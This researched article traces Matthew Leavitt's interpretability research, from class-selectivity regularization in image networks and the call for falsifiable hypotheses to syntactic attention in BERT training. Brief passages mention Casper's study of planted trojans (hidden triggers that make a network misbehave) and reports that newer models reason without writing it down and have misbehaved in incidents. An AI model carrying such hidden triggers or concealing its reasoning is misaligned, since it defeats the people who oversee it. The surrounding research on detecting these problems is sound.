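# Matthew Leavitt on falsifiable interpretability and phase transitions in training

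## From neuroscience to experiments on single units (to 2020)

Matthew L. Leavitt is a neuroscientist turned machine learning researcher. His early work in machine learning concerns interpretability, which tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Many interpretability researchers look for parts of a network that respond to something a person can recognize, such as dogs or favorable reviews, and treat those parts as the explanation. In 2020, Leavitt and Ari Morcos, who also came from neuroscience, tested this approach by changing how strongly the parts of a network specialized during training and measuring how well the network then performed. Networks often performed about as well, and sometimes better, when their parts specialized less. That year the two also argued that interpretability research needs claims that an experiment could prove wrong. Leavitt later turned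 to studying training data and co-founded the company DatologyAI.

### Neurons that help without being selective

For most of the twentieth century, the standard way to find out what a brain area does was to record from one neuron at a time, present a range of stimuli, and note which made the neuron fire most. A neuron that fires much more for some stimuli than for others is selective for them. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel won a Nobel Prize for work of this kind on the visual cortex. Such findings make it easy to assume that strongly selective neurons carry the information and that the others hardly matter.

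Leavitt's research on primates gave him a reason to doubt that step. In *Correlated variability modifies working memory fidelity in primate prefrontal neuronal ensembles* (2017), Leavitt, Pieper and colleagues used arrays of tiny electrodes to record from many neurons at once in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, while the animals did a task that required them to remember spatial information for a short time. They measured how the spike counts of pairs of neurons rose and fell together. They then trained a linear decoder, which takes a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, to read the remembered information from the group.

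Correlations between neurons could improve or worsen decoding, depending on the size of the group and what its neurons responded to. A fairly small group was enough for nearly the best possible decoding. The best small groups often included neurons that were poorly selective for the remembered information but improved decoding through their correlations with the others.

As a simplified example, suppose neuron A fires more when the animal remembers "left" than when it remembers "right", but its firing also drifts up and down from trial to trial for unrelated reasons. Neuron B fires equally for left and right, and shares A's drift. Someone studying the neurons separately would discard B as useless, but with both neurons, the decoder can use B's firing to subtract the drift from A's.

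A decoder measures what information is available in a group of neurons, which may differ from what the animal's brain uses. Even so, the result is a problem for any account that ranks neurons by their individual selectivity. Leavitt later cited it, along with other neuroscience, as a reason to suspect that single-neuron selectivity matters less than researchers once thought.

He pursued the suspicion in artificial networks at Facebook AI Research in Menlo Park, California, where he worked with Morcos in the Facebook AI Residency, a research training program. Artificial networks suit this purpose well because an experimenter can read every neuron and retrain the whole network from scratch under different conditions.

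### What removing a unit can and cannot show

An artificial neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons, called units. Each unit adds up weighted signals from the layer before and passes on a number, its activation. In the image networks that Leavitt and Morcos studied, a unit is a feature map, the grid of responses that one small pattern detector produces as it slides across the picture. They averaged the grid to get one activation per unit per image.

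Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to make a number called the loss as small as possible. The formula for the loss is the training objective. For classifying images, researchers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If that probability is 0.9, the loss on that image is about 0.1; if it is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Researchers can add a term to the objective, called a regularizer, that rewards or penalizes a chosen property of the network. Training then has to balance the regularizer against the cross-entropy.

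Class selectivity is how much more strongly a unit responds to one category of input than to the others. It is appealing because a unit that responds mostly to cats seems easy to label. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues drew wide attention by reporting a unit that tracked the sentiment of a text, in a network trained only to predict text. The same year, Chris Olah and colleagues published images showing what individual units in a vision network responded to. Many studies followed these two.

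To find out whether such units matter, researchers mostly used ablation, which means setting a unit's activity to zero in a trained network and seeing what changes. Their findings conflicted. Morcos and three co-authors reported in 2018 that networks with more selective units did no better on new images, and sometimes did worse. Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues got the same result when they removed single units, but selectivity looked beneficial when they removed units cumulatively. Bolei Zhou and colleagues found that removing a selective unit hurt accuracy on particular classes (not always the class the unit preferred) while accuracy on other classes rose to compensate. Results also conflicted in work on language, where one group found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing others, and another found that removing the well-known sentiment unit had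 no clear effect.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2021, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) traced much of this confusion to ablation. When an experimenter removes a unit from a trained network, every other unit has already adjusted to its presence. A drop in accuracy shows that the trained network relied on the unit, but not whether a network needs to learn selective units at all, since one that had never had them might have found another way to do the task.

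Redundancy can cause the opposite error. If three units carry the same essential information, removing any one of them changes little, because the other two still carry it. The experimenter may then conclude that the information is unimportant, even though the network cannot work without it.

### A knob for selectivity

Their remedy was a training intervention, an experiment that changes a property while the network learns and not only afterwards. For that they needed a measure of selectivity that could go into the training objective, and they adapted one from neuroscience. For each unit, take its average activation for each class of image. Let m be the largest of these averages, and r the mean response to all the other classes. The selectivity index is

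SI = (m − r) / (m + r + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant (0.0000001) that prevents division by zero when a unit never responds at all. Take a unit whose average activation is 6 for cats and 2 for everything else. Its index is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2), or 0.5. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to cats alone scores 1.

The index misses some kinds of information, as the authors acknowledged. If a unit responds at 6 to five of ten classes and at 0 to the other five, it splits the classes cleanly in half. Yet its index is only about 0.38, because four of the nine classes compared with the top one also get a response of 6. In the paper's results, a low index therefore means that a unit does not single out one class, though the unit may still be informative.

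What made the index suitable was that it is differentiable: one can calculate how a small change in any weight would change it, which is what training requires. Leavitt and Morcos averaged the index over the units in each layer, then over the layers, so that the later layers, which have more units, would not dominate. They put the result into the loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α × (mean SI)

When α is positive, training favors selectivity because greater selectivity lowers the loss. When α is negative, the minus signs cancel and selectivity adds to the loss. At α = −1, for instance, a mean index of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, while a mean index of 0.22 adds only 0.22. At α = 0, training is ordinary. The selectivity term excludes the output layer, whose units have to be selective because each one stands for a class.

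They used three convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time. They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR10, which has ten classes. For each setting of α, they trained 20 copies from different random starting points to separate real effects from chance.

Before giving the results of reducing selectivity, the paper explains what each possible outcome would mean. Accuracy should rise if selectivity had been impairing the networks, fall if networks need it to represent the classes well, and stay the same if it is a by-product of learning.

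### Less selectivity, and more

In ResNet18, moderately reducing selectivity raised test accuracy. Without the regularizer, accuracy was 51.57% and mean selectivity was 0.35. Accuracy peaked at 53.60% at α = −1, where selectivity was 0.22. Every value tested from −0.1 to −2.5 gave a statistically significant improvement. The gain shrank past the peak, and at α = −3 accuracy was back at its unregularized level, with selectivity at 0.12, about a third of its natural value. Accuracy fell increasingly below that level only beyond α = −3.5.

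The other two networks showed no such gain, but they lost little accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos could cut ResNet20's mean selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no effect on accuracy, and by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, with a loss of around 2%. For VGG16, a fivefold cut lowered accuracy by half a percent and a tenfold cut by about 1%. The improvement therefore appeared in only one network on one dataset, while most of the selectivity proved dispensable in all three networks. The second finding is better supported, and it matters more for interpretability because it concerns what a network needs rather than how to gain two more points of accuracy.

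Increasing selectivity was much more damaging than reducing it. Leavitt and Morcos had expected extra selectivity to either help or do nothing, because it is so common in brains and artificial networks. Instead, ResNet18's accuracy fell significantly at the smallest positive α they tried, 0.1, and kept falling, to about 25% at α = 5. ResNet20's accuracy declined even more steeply. At a strength of 2, a ResNet18 trained against selectivity was about 6% more accurate than one trained for it. "Trained networks seem to be perched precariously at a performance cliff," they wrote, meaning that ordinary training takes selectivity about as far as it can go before it does harm.

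Dead units, which no longer respond to any image, don't explain most of the collapse in ResNet20. Strong regularization for selectivity left many of its units dead, which reduced the network's capacity. When the authors repeated the experiment with an activation function that keeps units from dying, the dead units disappeared but most of the damage remained. The way the selectivity index is calculated doesn't explain the result either. Because the index is a ratio, a unit can score very high by not responding to nearly every image and responding faintly to a handful from one class. But in ResNet20 at α = 0.7, where accuracy had already dropped by 5%, most units still responded to more than 80% of the images.

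The effect of selectivity depended somewhat on the layer. When the authors applied the regularizer to only the first three layers, reducing selectivity improved ResNet18's accuracy and had little or no effect on ResNet20's. In the last three layers, reducing selectivity improved ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percent at best and lowered ResNet20's. They concluded that selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones. That seems reasonable, since the late layers are closest to the classification output. But increasing selectivity in the last three layers also lowered accuracy in both networks, which the authors had not expected.

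### Had the selectivity only moved?

A serious objection to this argument is that the regularizer acts on individual units, so a network might satisfy it by spreading each preference over several units. No single unit would then respond mainly to cats, but some weighted sum of ten units still would. Geometrically, a layer's activity is a point in a space with one axis for each unit, and selectivity could have rotated away from those axes without weakening. Networks would then still depend on selectivity, and the experiment would have shown only that it need not be in individual units.

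Leavitt and Morcos tested this in two ways. One used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method that compares two sets of activity and ignores any difference that a rotation could explain. Networks that start from different random weights never match exactly, so they used the CCA distance between pairs of low-selectivity networks trained with the same α as a baseline. They compared it with the distance between low-selectivity networks and ordinary ones. If the regularizer had only rotated the representation, the two distances should have been about equal. In ResNet18 the distance to ordinary networks was significantly larger at every setting except the weakest, α = −0.1, and in ResNet20 it was larger at every setting. The gap widened as the regularizer got stronger.

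That rules out a pure rotation, but it does not by itself show that selectivity fell, since a representation can change in many ways. In the other test, the authors searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions, each a weighted combination of units, with the highest possible selectivity index. This gives an upper limit on how much selectivity could be recovered by recombining units linearly. The limit fell as the penalty on selectivity grew, so the regularizer had reduced selectivity in combinations of units as well.

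The reduction was only partial. The best combinations were always more selective than the units themselves, as expected from a search for the maximum. In the last two convolutional layers, the amount of selectivity that could be recovered was much the same for every value of α. Directions that are close to class-selective therefore survive near the output even in networks whose single units have little preference. This is consistent with the authors' argument that information can sit in a pattern across many units rather than in any one of them, and that researchers who inspect units one by one will miss it.

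They claimed that class selectivity in individual units is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network of this kind to classify images, and can even hinder it. They cautioned that they had tested only convolutional networks trained to classify images, and that the results might reflect quirks of the benchmark datasets. The regularizer was on throughout training, so the experiment compares whole training runs and cannot show whether selectivity matters more at some stages than at others. Leavitt later helped to show that selectivity does matter early in training.

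### Robustness cuts both ways

In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) used the same regularizer to test how selectivity affects performance on altered images. Reducing selectivity improved accuracy on images with natural corruptions such as noise and blur. At α = −2, ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet pictures rose from 13.5% to 17%, with gains on all 15 types of corruption. However, networks resisted adversarial attacks, in which someone calculates tiny pixel changes to fool a particular network, better when selectivity was increased. Training a network to resist these attacks also made its units more selective.

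To explain this, the authors proposed that units in low-selectivity networks respond to changes in the input more consistently, both across images and across units. Random damage is diluted across many such units, but an attacker who can choose the change has more to exploit. Raising or lowering selectivity made little difference on ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

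## The 2020 argument for falsifiable interpretability research

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (October 2020), Leavitt and Morcos treated class selectivity as one case of a wider problem. They argued that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition, tested it too little, and had sometimes mistaken a feeling of understanding for progress. The two contributed equally, and a version of the paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS lists Morcos first. They did not present their recommendations as new. Zachary Lipton, and Finale Doshi-Velez with Been Kim, had already asked for more rigor about what interpretability is and what it is for, while Leavitt and Morcos wrote about how to do the research.

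Their opening example comes from statistics. In one dimension, the Gaussian distribution is the familiar bell curve, with most values near the middle. In two dimensions it looks like a smooth hill. In thousands of dimensions, almost no points lie near the center, contrary to what the low-dimensional cases suggest. If each of n coordinates is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared distance from the center is a sum of n squared draws that average 1 each, so the distance is close to √n. With 10,000 dimensions, nearly every point is between 98 and 102 units from the center, in a thin shell like a soap bubble. The density is still highest at the center, but the region around it has so little volume that hardly any points fall there.

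A network layer with 10,000 units has 10,000 dimensions, so pictures in two or three dimensions can mislead. Leavitt and Morcos called intuition essential, but they wanted researchers to check it each time they extended it to a new case.

"Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research" identifies a shortage of falsifiable hypotheses as the field's main obstacle. A falsifiable hypothesis states in advance which result would show it to be wrong, and the claim that a unit "represents dogs" does not do this by itself. Other habits made the problem worse. Researchers were fond of visualizations, which can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the pictures are accurate. They often failed to verify that what their methods measured mattered to how the network works. Many judged examples by eye instead of measuring, which invites cherry-picking and cannot cover enough models, images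 and settings for a reliable conclusion. Many who offered methods for explaining networks to people ran no controlled experiments with people.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

Saliency methods mark the parts of an input that supposedly mattered for a network's decision. Most use the gradient. For an image classified as "cat", they calculate how much the "cat" score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and they show this as a heatmap. If the cat's ears light up, the viewer concludes that the network recognized the cat by its ears. By 2020 researchers were using such maps on chest X-rays and other medical images, where a misleading map could harm patients.

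Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues had pointed out in 2017 that plain gradients can wrongly give an input feature no saliency even when changing that feature changes the output. Suppose the score rises as a pixel brightens from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At a brightness of 2, the gradient is zero, so the saliency map leaves the pixel blank, even though darkening it to 0 would lower the score.

They also held that two networks with identical outputs should get identical maps. Leavitt and Morcos repeated this requirement in October but qualified it in the workshop version. A researcher who cares about differences between the networks' intermediate layers needs a method that distinguishes the networks.

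The most damaging evidence came from Julius Adebayo and colleagues in 2018. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, which wipes out everything it has learned, and ran the saliency methods again. If a map explains the network's decision, it should now look very different, but with many methods it barely changed. The maps also barely changed for networks trained on shuffled labels, where the label "cat" is unrelated to what is in the picture. Many of the maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in an image without using a trained network.

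Leavitt and Morcos explained why such maps had seemed so convincing. Gradient methods tend to emphasize edges, which people also find eye-catching. A map that traces a cat's outline therefore looks like a sensible reason for calling it a cat, whichever network it comes from. They wrote that the methods "provided the answer we wanted to hear", whether or not it was true. Exposing this took no advanced technique, since most of the evidence came from random weights and a rank correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree in ranking the pixels by importance.

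User studies were not encouraging either. In 2017 Arjun Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that saliency maps did not help people predict the answers of a network that answers questions about images. In 2020 Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues found only a weak improvement in people's predictions. Predicting outputs is just one possible use, and a map might still help someone notice that a network relies on a watermark, for example. But a map that stays the same when the network changes cannot do even that. The criticism applies to many saliency methods but not all. Some of the critics designed better methods, and other researchers then found further flaws in those.

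### The image that activates a unit most

To find out what a unit responds to, researchers often search a dataset for the images that activate it most, or adjust an image's pixels until the activation is as high as possible. Leavitt and Morcos warned that the resulting images encourage people to assume too readily that the images are typical of what the unit responds to, that the unit has a clearly defined job, and that its behavior is typical of the network.

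An example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár shows how the picture can be atypical. In it, a unit detects random static, in which every pixel is an independent Gaussian draw around medium gray. The unit's activation is higher the more probable an image is as static. The single most probable image has every pixel exactly at the average, so a search for the input that activates the unit most ends at a plain gray square. But the gray square is at the center of the soap bubble, and actual static almost never comes near it. Among the images the unit is likely to receive, it responds most to static, and the gray square doesn't show that.

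Leavitt and Morcos cited the conflicting ablation studies and their own selectivity experiments as evidence against the other assumptions. They concluded that class selectivity in single units "may be a red herring", and that researchers should study distributed representations, meaning patterns across many units. Yet they also praised work by David Bau and colleagues, who found sets of units in an image-generating network that control whether windows or people appear in the picture. When Morcos and Leavitt (2021) turned *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* into a conference tutorial, they cited that work in their slides as a case where individual, interpretable units do change what a network does. They objected to assuming that a unit matters without testing it.

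### Four versions of one hypothesis

Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to test falsifiable hypotheses, to be more skeptical of a picture the more intuitive it feels, to quantify wherever possible, and to check with users that an explanation helps them. They illustrate the first recommendation by improving one claim step by step.

The very weak version is that feature-selective neurons "are the foundation" of how a deep network functions. No experiment could refute this, because nobody has said what it would mean for them not to be the foundation.

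The weak version of the hypothesis is that if feature selectivity is important, we should find feature-selective neurons. That is an advance because it could turn out to be false. But finding some would prove little, since a few neurons will look selective by chance and the hypothesis sets no threshold for how many there should be. Selective neurons could also exist without doing anything useful. Finding none would not be conclusive either, as Morcos and Leavitt noted in the tutorial, because the researcher may have searched in the wrong way.

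The average version replaces "important" with "necessary" and names an experiment. If feature selectivity is necessary for the best test accuracy, ablating selective units should lower accuracy. This is a causal claim, but it still lacks a comparison. If ablating any unit, selective or not, lowers accuracy, the prediction could come true even if selectivity is irrelevant.

The strong version predicts where the damage will occur and how large it will be. Ablating a curve-selective unit should reduce accuracy on images with curves, such as those of round objects, in proportion to the unit's selectivity. The strong version also includes a rival hypothesis. If the network relies more on selectivity spread across units, ablating a curve-selective direction (a combination of units) should do more damage than ablating single units. Running both ablations shows which account fits better.

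This is an improvement, but Leavitt and Morcos overstated it when they wrote that the two ablations separate necessity from sufficiency. Earlier in the paper, they had written that ablating single neurons cannot show whether selectivity is sufficient for good performance, or whether a network has to learn it. The earlier statement is correct, and it also applies to removing directions, since both procedures act on a trained network. In the tutorial, they no longer list separating necessity from sufficiency among the strong version's advantages. To test whether networks need curve selectivity, one would have to penalize it during training, as Leavitt and Morcos had done with class selectivity.

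The comparison between units and directions needs one more control. A direction that combines fifty units may carry more of the layer's activity than any single unit, so removing it could do more damage for reasons unrelated to curves. Removing random directions that carry the same amount of activity would show how much damage to expect from losing that much activity alone.

### Objections

The selectivity experiments concern classes, while Chris Olah and colleagues study units that respond to features such as curves, which occur in many classes. Suppose a curve detector has an average activation of 3 for the class with the most curves and 2 for all the others. Its class selectivity index is (3 − 2) / (3 + 2), or 0.2, however accurately it detects curves. A penalty on class selectivity puts little pressure on a unit like this, so the finding that networks can do without most of their class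 selectivity is little evidence about whether they need curve detectors. The standard of evidence in the strong hypothesis, which uses a curve detector as its example, still applies to Olah's work. But the experiments on classes don't fully support the advice to turn from single units to distributed representations.

Another objection is that a young field has to explore before it can state precise hypotheses. Leavitt and Morcos largely agreed. They wrote that an interpretability method need not test anything itself, and can instead suggest an idea for researchers to test in some other way. The remaining disagreement is over how much a method contributes by suggesting ideas. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examines the common argument that interpretability tools are best suited to generating hypotheses because their outputs are too unreliable to trust fully. Its authors took four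 published cases in which such a tool had found the cause of a language model's odd behavior, asked language models for their five best guesses about each case, and counted how often the tool's answer came first or in the top three. Investigators already have other typical discoveries in mind at the start, such as that a model suspects it is being tested. The authors still saw value in generating hypotheses for other work, such as scanning large numbers of transcripts. On this view, a tool deserves credit for exploration when it finds something people would not have thought of without it.

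Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, thinks falsifiability is too low a standard. A method can pass a quantitative, falsifiable test and still be useless to an engineer, and Casper includes some of his own earlier work as examples. He wants researchers to judge methods by whether they help with practical tasks. In 2023 Casper and co-authors tested nine methods on networks with 12 planted trojans, hidden triggers that make a network misbehave. People used each method's output to identify the trigger in a multiple-choice test. Even with the better methods, they chose correctly less than half the time on average.

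Leavitt and Morcos's call for user studies partly meets this demand. But a tool might help people find trojans even if the explanation behind it is wrong, and a finding can be correct and important without having an immediate use, as with the finding that networks can do without most of their class selectivity. Casper's test is better for deciding whether to rely on a tool, but it cannot replace a test of the explanation itself for someone who wants to know how a network works.

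### The same controls on newer methods

Many researchers have since moved from studying single units to studying directions, often with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers call these directions features and usually label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most. The method fits the advice to study patterns across units, but when researchers label features this way, they again risk trusting whatever looks meaningful.

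Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomized weights. To score a feature, a language model describes what activates it, and then a model uses the description to tell correctly marked passages from incorrectly marked ones. In many settings the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. When the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of words, scores fell close to chance, so the scores do measure something, but not necessarily anything the model learned. Features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few particular words, which makes them easy to describe, whereas features from the trained models became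 more abstract in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore attributed the problem to the scores and did not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing real. Their work is similar in substance to Leavitt and Morcos's 2020 paper, but they did not cite it and took the control from Adebayo and colleagues.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the autoencoder rather than the language model. These partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. One of the versions could still learn a considerable amount, because each direction could turn up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. Their experiment on artificial data avoids this problem. They generated activity from 3,200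 known features, some much more common than others, and checked how many the autoencoders recovered. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, while accounting for 71% of the variation in the activity. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case only 30% of the features were the same between runs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the method uncovers a single list of features the model uses.

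Falsifiability has become a common demand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, made it part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability, the branch that looks for the causal steps inside a network. They cite Leavitt and Morcos only in a footnote, as an overview of earlier work. *Position* (2026) has a checklist for explainability papers that includes whether their claims are falsifiable, and gives Adebayo's tests as a model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) draws on the 2020 paper more directly, citing it with Adebayo's among examples of interpretations that fail sanity checks. The paper also says that researchers have commonly confused hypotheses with conclusions.

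Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) discuss the 2020 argument most fully, in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They judge that causal and mechanistic research meets Leavitt and Morcos's standard better than heatmaps did, and that its hypotheses are weakly to moderately falsifiable. But they think many current claims still fall short, because changing one feature often affects several behaviors, the same change does not work reliably on similar inputs, and several different features can seem to control the same behavior. As an example, they cite a feature for refusing requests that other researchers had found using chat data, which failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

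Two leading teams have moved in the direction Casper wanted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reported that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress empirically. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully explaining networks to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss problems. Another is the need to investigate incidents in which models have misbehaved, which Lindsey writes often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An account of that thinking is falsifiable if it implies that the model would have acted differently without some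 feature of the situation, because investigators can remove that feature and run the model again.

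## Experiments on how structure forms during training (2023 to 2025)

The 2020 experiments left open why image networks learn class selectivity if they can do without most of it. Leavitt, by then at the machine learning company MosaicML, returned to the question in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai et al., 2023), sharing last authorship with Morcos and Stéphane Deny. The team tracked selectivity in ResNet-50, a larger network than those used in 2020, as it learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

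### Selectivity matters at the start

The authors expected selectivity to rise fast and then level off, as accuracy does. It rose steeply in the first epoch (one full pass through the training images), but in the early and intermediate layers it fell over the next few epochs and settled at a lower level. Only the layers nearest the output stayed highly selective.

To test whether the network relied on these units, the researchers ablated more and more units at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In the early and intermediate layers, this did more damage during the first epochs than later, though one of the three groups of layers showed the pattern only weakly. Ablating units in random order did about the same damage at every stage, and always more than ablating the most selective units first. These layers therefore relied on selective units more early in training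 than later, but even early on they relied more on other units.

The authors then applied the 2020 penalty to the early and intermediate layers, at a strength of α = −20, and varied when it began. When the penalty began at the start of training, accuracy was significantly lower on both training images and new ones, and the network had not caught up after 60 epochs. When it began at epoch 5, the network did almost as well as an ordinary one. Starting at epoch 1 did about as little harm, so the effect comes from the first epoch. At α = −1, the starting time made little difference. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 gave the same result at α = −20. Adding selectivity in the early epochs did not help.

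This qualifies the 2020 finding, since a network learns badly only when selectivity is heavily penalized from the first epoch onward. The selective units found in trained networks may be leftovers from that early stage, which the paper compares to vestigial organs. The paper also notes that its networks tolerated a penalty of −20 from epoch 5, whereas much weaker penalties had ruined networks in 2020. Those results aren't directly comparable, because the main 2020 experiments also penalized the late layers, which do need selectivity. The comparison between starting times doesn't have this problem.

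The researchers call the early stage "critical", which is a little strong, because the network caught up by epoch 20 when they lifted the penalty after four epochs. It seems to need some period of learning without the penalty, but that period need not come first. Nobody knows why it needs one. The researchers noticed that early and late layers represent images in very similar ways during the first epochs, and they speculated that late layers rely on crude class signals from early ones until something better develops.

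### Attention heads that follow grammar

Leavitt was the fourth of five authors on a similar experiment with language. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words in text. They presented the work at ICLR in 2024 and revised it in March 2025.

Each layer of BERT has several attention heads, which pass information between words. For each word, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the words in the text, and words with more weight contribute more.

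Linguists describe a sentence as a set of dependencies, in which every word but one modifies another word, called its parent. In "The dog chased a red ball", the parent of "red" is "ball", and the parent of "ball" is "chased". Earlier researchers had found BERT heads that each specialize in one such relation. One head may link adjectives to their nouns, and another objects to their verbs. Chen and colleagues call this tendency syntactic attention structure (SAS).

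Other researchers had also found that removing specialized heads from a trained model did more damage than removing other heads. Chen and colleagues objected that this cannot show whether a model has to learn specialized heads. Leavitt and Morcos had made a similar objection about single units. Chen and colleagues wanted to watch SAS form and then interfere with it.

The researchers measured SAS with the unlabeled attachment score (UAS). For each word, a head's predicted parent is the other word with the strongest attention link to it, in either direction. They chose the most accurate head for each type of relation and calculated the share of all parents that these heads identified correctly. Suppose a text has 60 adjectives and 40 objects. If the best head for adjectives identifies 45 parents correctly and the best head for objects identifies 15, the UAS is 60 out of 100, or 0.6.

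The researchers measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, one sentence is acceptable ("These patients do respect themselves") and the other is not ("These patients do respect himself"). The researchers hid each word in turn and added up the log probabilities the model gave to the hidden words. The model was correct if the acceptable sentence got the higher total, so guessing would score 0.5.

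To date a sudden change, they looked for the point where the slope of a curve increases most. For a score f at step t, and a fixed interval Δ, they chose the t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Suppose the UAS is 0.09 at step 10,000, 0.10 at 15,000, 0.12 at 20,000, 0.40 at 25,000 and 0.45 at 30,000. The UAS rises by 0.02 in the interval before step 20,000 and by 0.28 in the interval after it, a difference of 0.26. The same difference is 0.01 at step 15,000 and −0.23 at 25,000. The rule therefore places the break at 20,000, where the difference is largest and the jump begins. Because the rule picks out a point on any curve, even a smooth one, one has to look at the curves to tell whether there was a jump at all.

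### First the structure, then the ability

In ordinary training, BERT's loss dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. The UAS rose sharply at the start of the drop and then leveled off. The loss fell further before the BLiMP score began to rise sharply. The order was the same in all three training runs.

A consistent order suggests that grammatical ability depends on SAS, but both could also result from something else that happens slightly earlier. To test the dependence, Chen and colleagues added a regularizer to the loss:

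loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum of γ over all grammatically linked pairs)

For each pair of words, γ is the strongest attention weight that any head gives from the first word to the second, plus the strongest from the second to the first. If those weights are 0.6 and 0.3, γ is 0.9. A positive λ penalizes such attention and suppresses SAS, while a negative λ promotes it. The researchers also trained models in which they suppressed SAS briefly and then set λ to zero. The table gives averages over three runs.

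| Training | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| SAS promoted | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| SAS suppressed | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| SAS suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Suppressing SAS throughout training lowered the BLiMP score to 0.67. Promoting SAS raised the loss more than suppressing it did but left BLiMP unharmed, so the damage from suppression is at least partly specific to grammar and not just the result of a worse model overall. A model can still handle much of what BLiMP tests with hardly any SAS, since 0.67 is well above chance. Leavitt and his coauthors wrote that SAS is necessary for grammatical abilities, but they also acknowledged that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of them. The results better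 support the claim that SAS is necessary for full performance.

Promoting SAS did not significantly improve the model's BLiMP score at 100,000 steps, and it worsened results on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks attempted after further training. The model averaged 0.59 on GLUE, compared with 0.74 for ordinary BERT. As with class selectivity in 2020, increasing an interpretable property did not improve the model.

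The timing, however, is the reverse of what Ranadive and colleagues found. An image network performs badly if selectivity is strongly penalized from the start of training, but the penalty does little harm if it is introduced later. BERT doesn't need SAS at the start, but its performance gets worse if the suppression continues.

### A competing strategy

When Chen and colleagues suppressed SAS, the loss had a separate break near step 6,000, well before SAS normally appears. They concluded that the model was learning a different strategy, which relies more on words from across the text than on close grammatical neighbors. They tested this by hiding a word inside passages of different lengths. The suppressed model's predictions improved first in the longest passages and later in shorter ones. Its attention also settled on a few words that were not necessarily the nearest. They considered the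 attention evidence weak because a high attention weight does not guarantee that a word influenced the output.

The effect of lifting the suppression depended on when they did it. If they stopped well before step 6,000, SAS appeared sooner than usual and its jump was larger. If they stopped after the competing strategy had taken hold, the jump in SAS did not come back, but the damage was limited. Stopping during the transition itself produced the worst models by every measure. The pattern was much the same when they trained every model for 50,000 steps after the suppression ended, so a lack of recovery time doesn't explain it.

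Their explanation is that the model is unstable during a phase transition. If the objective changes while the weights are partway to a solution that suits the old one, neither strategy ends up working well. This fits the results, although the experiment shows only when the damage occurs, not how.

The authors connected the competition to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple solutions first, sometimes at the expense of better ones. On this view, SAS is a simple solution that the model learns too early in ordinary training. Delaying it gives the model time to learn other patterns, which then help it acquire SAS.

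The evidence for a harmful bias is thin. Brief suppression lowered the loss only from 1.77 to 1.75 at 100,000 steps, and the authors had picked 3,000 steps as the best duration by that same loss, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. By 300,000 steps, both versions had a loss of 1.55, so suppression made training slightly faster but did not make the final model measurably better. The two kinds of model still differed somewhat more in their predictions than ordinary runs differ from one another, so early suppression may have a lasting effect.

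### Other limits of the SAS result

SAS does not predict which models are good at grammar. Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between UAS and either BLiMP or the loss across 25 publicly available BERT models with different random seeds. This is compatible with the suppression experiment if a model needs a certain amount of SAS but gains nothing from more, since all 25 models may have had enough.

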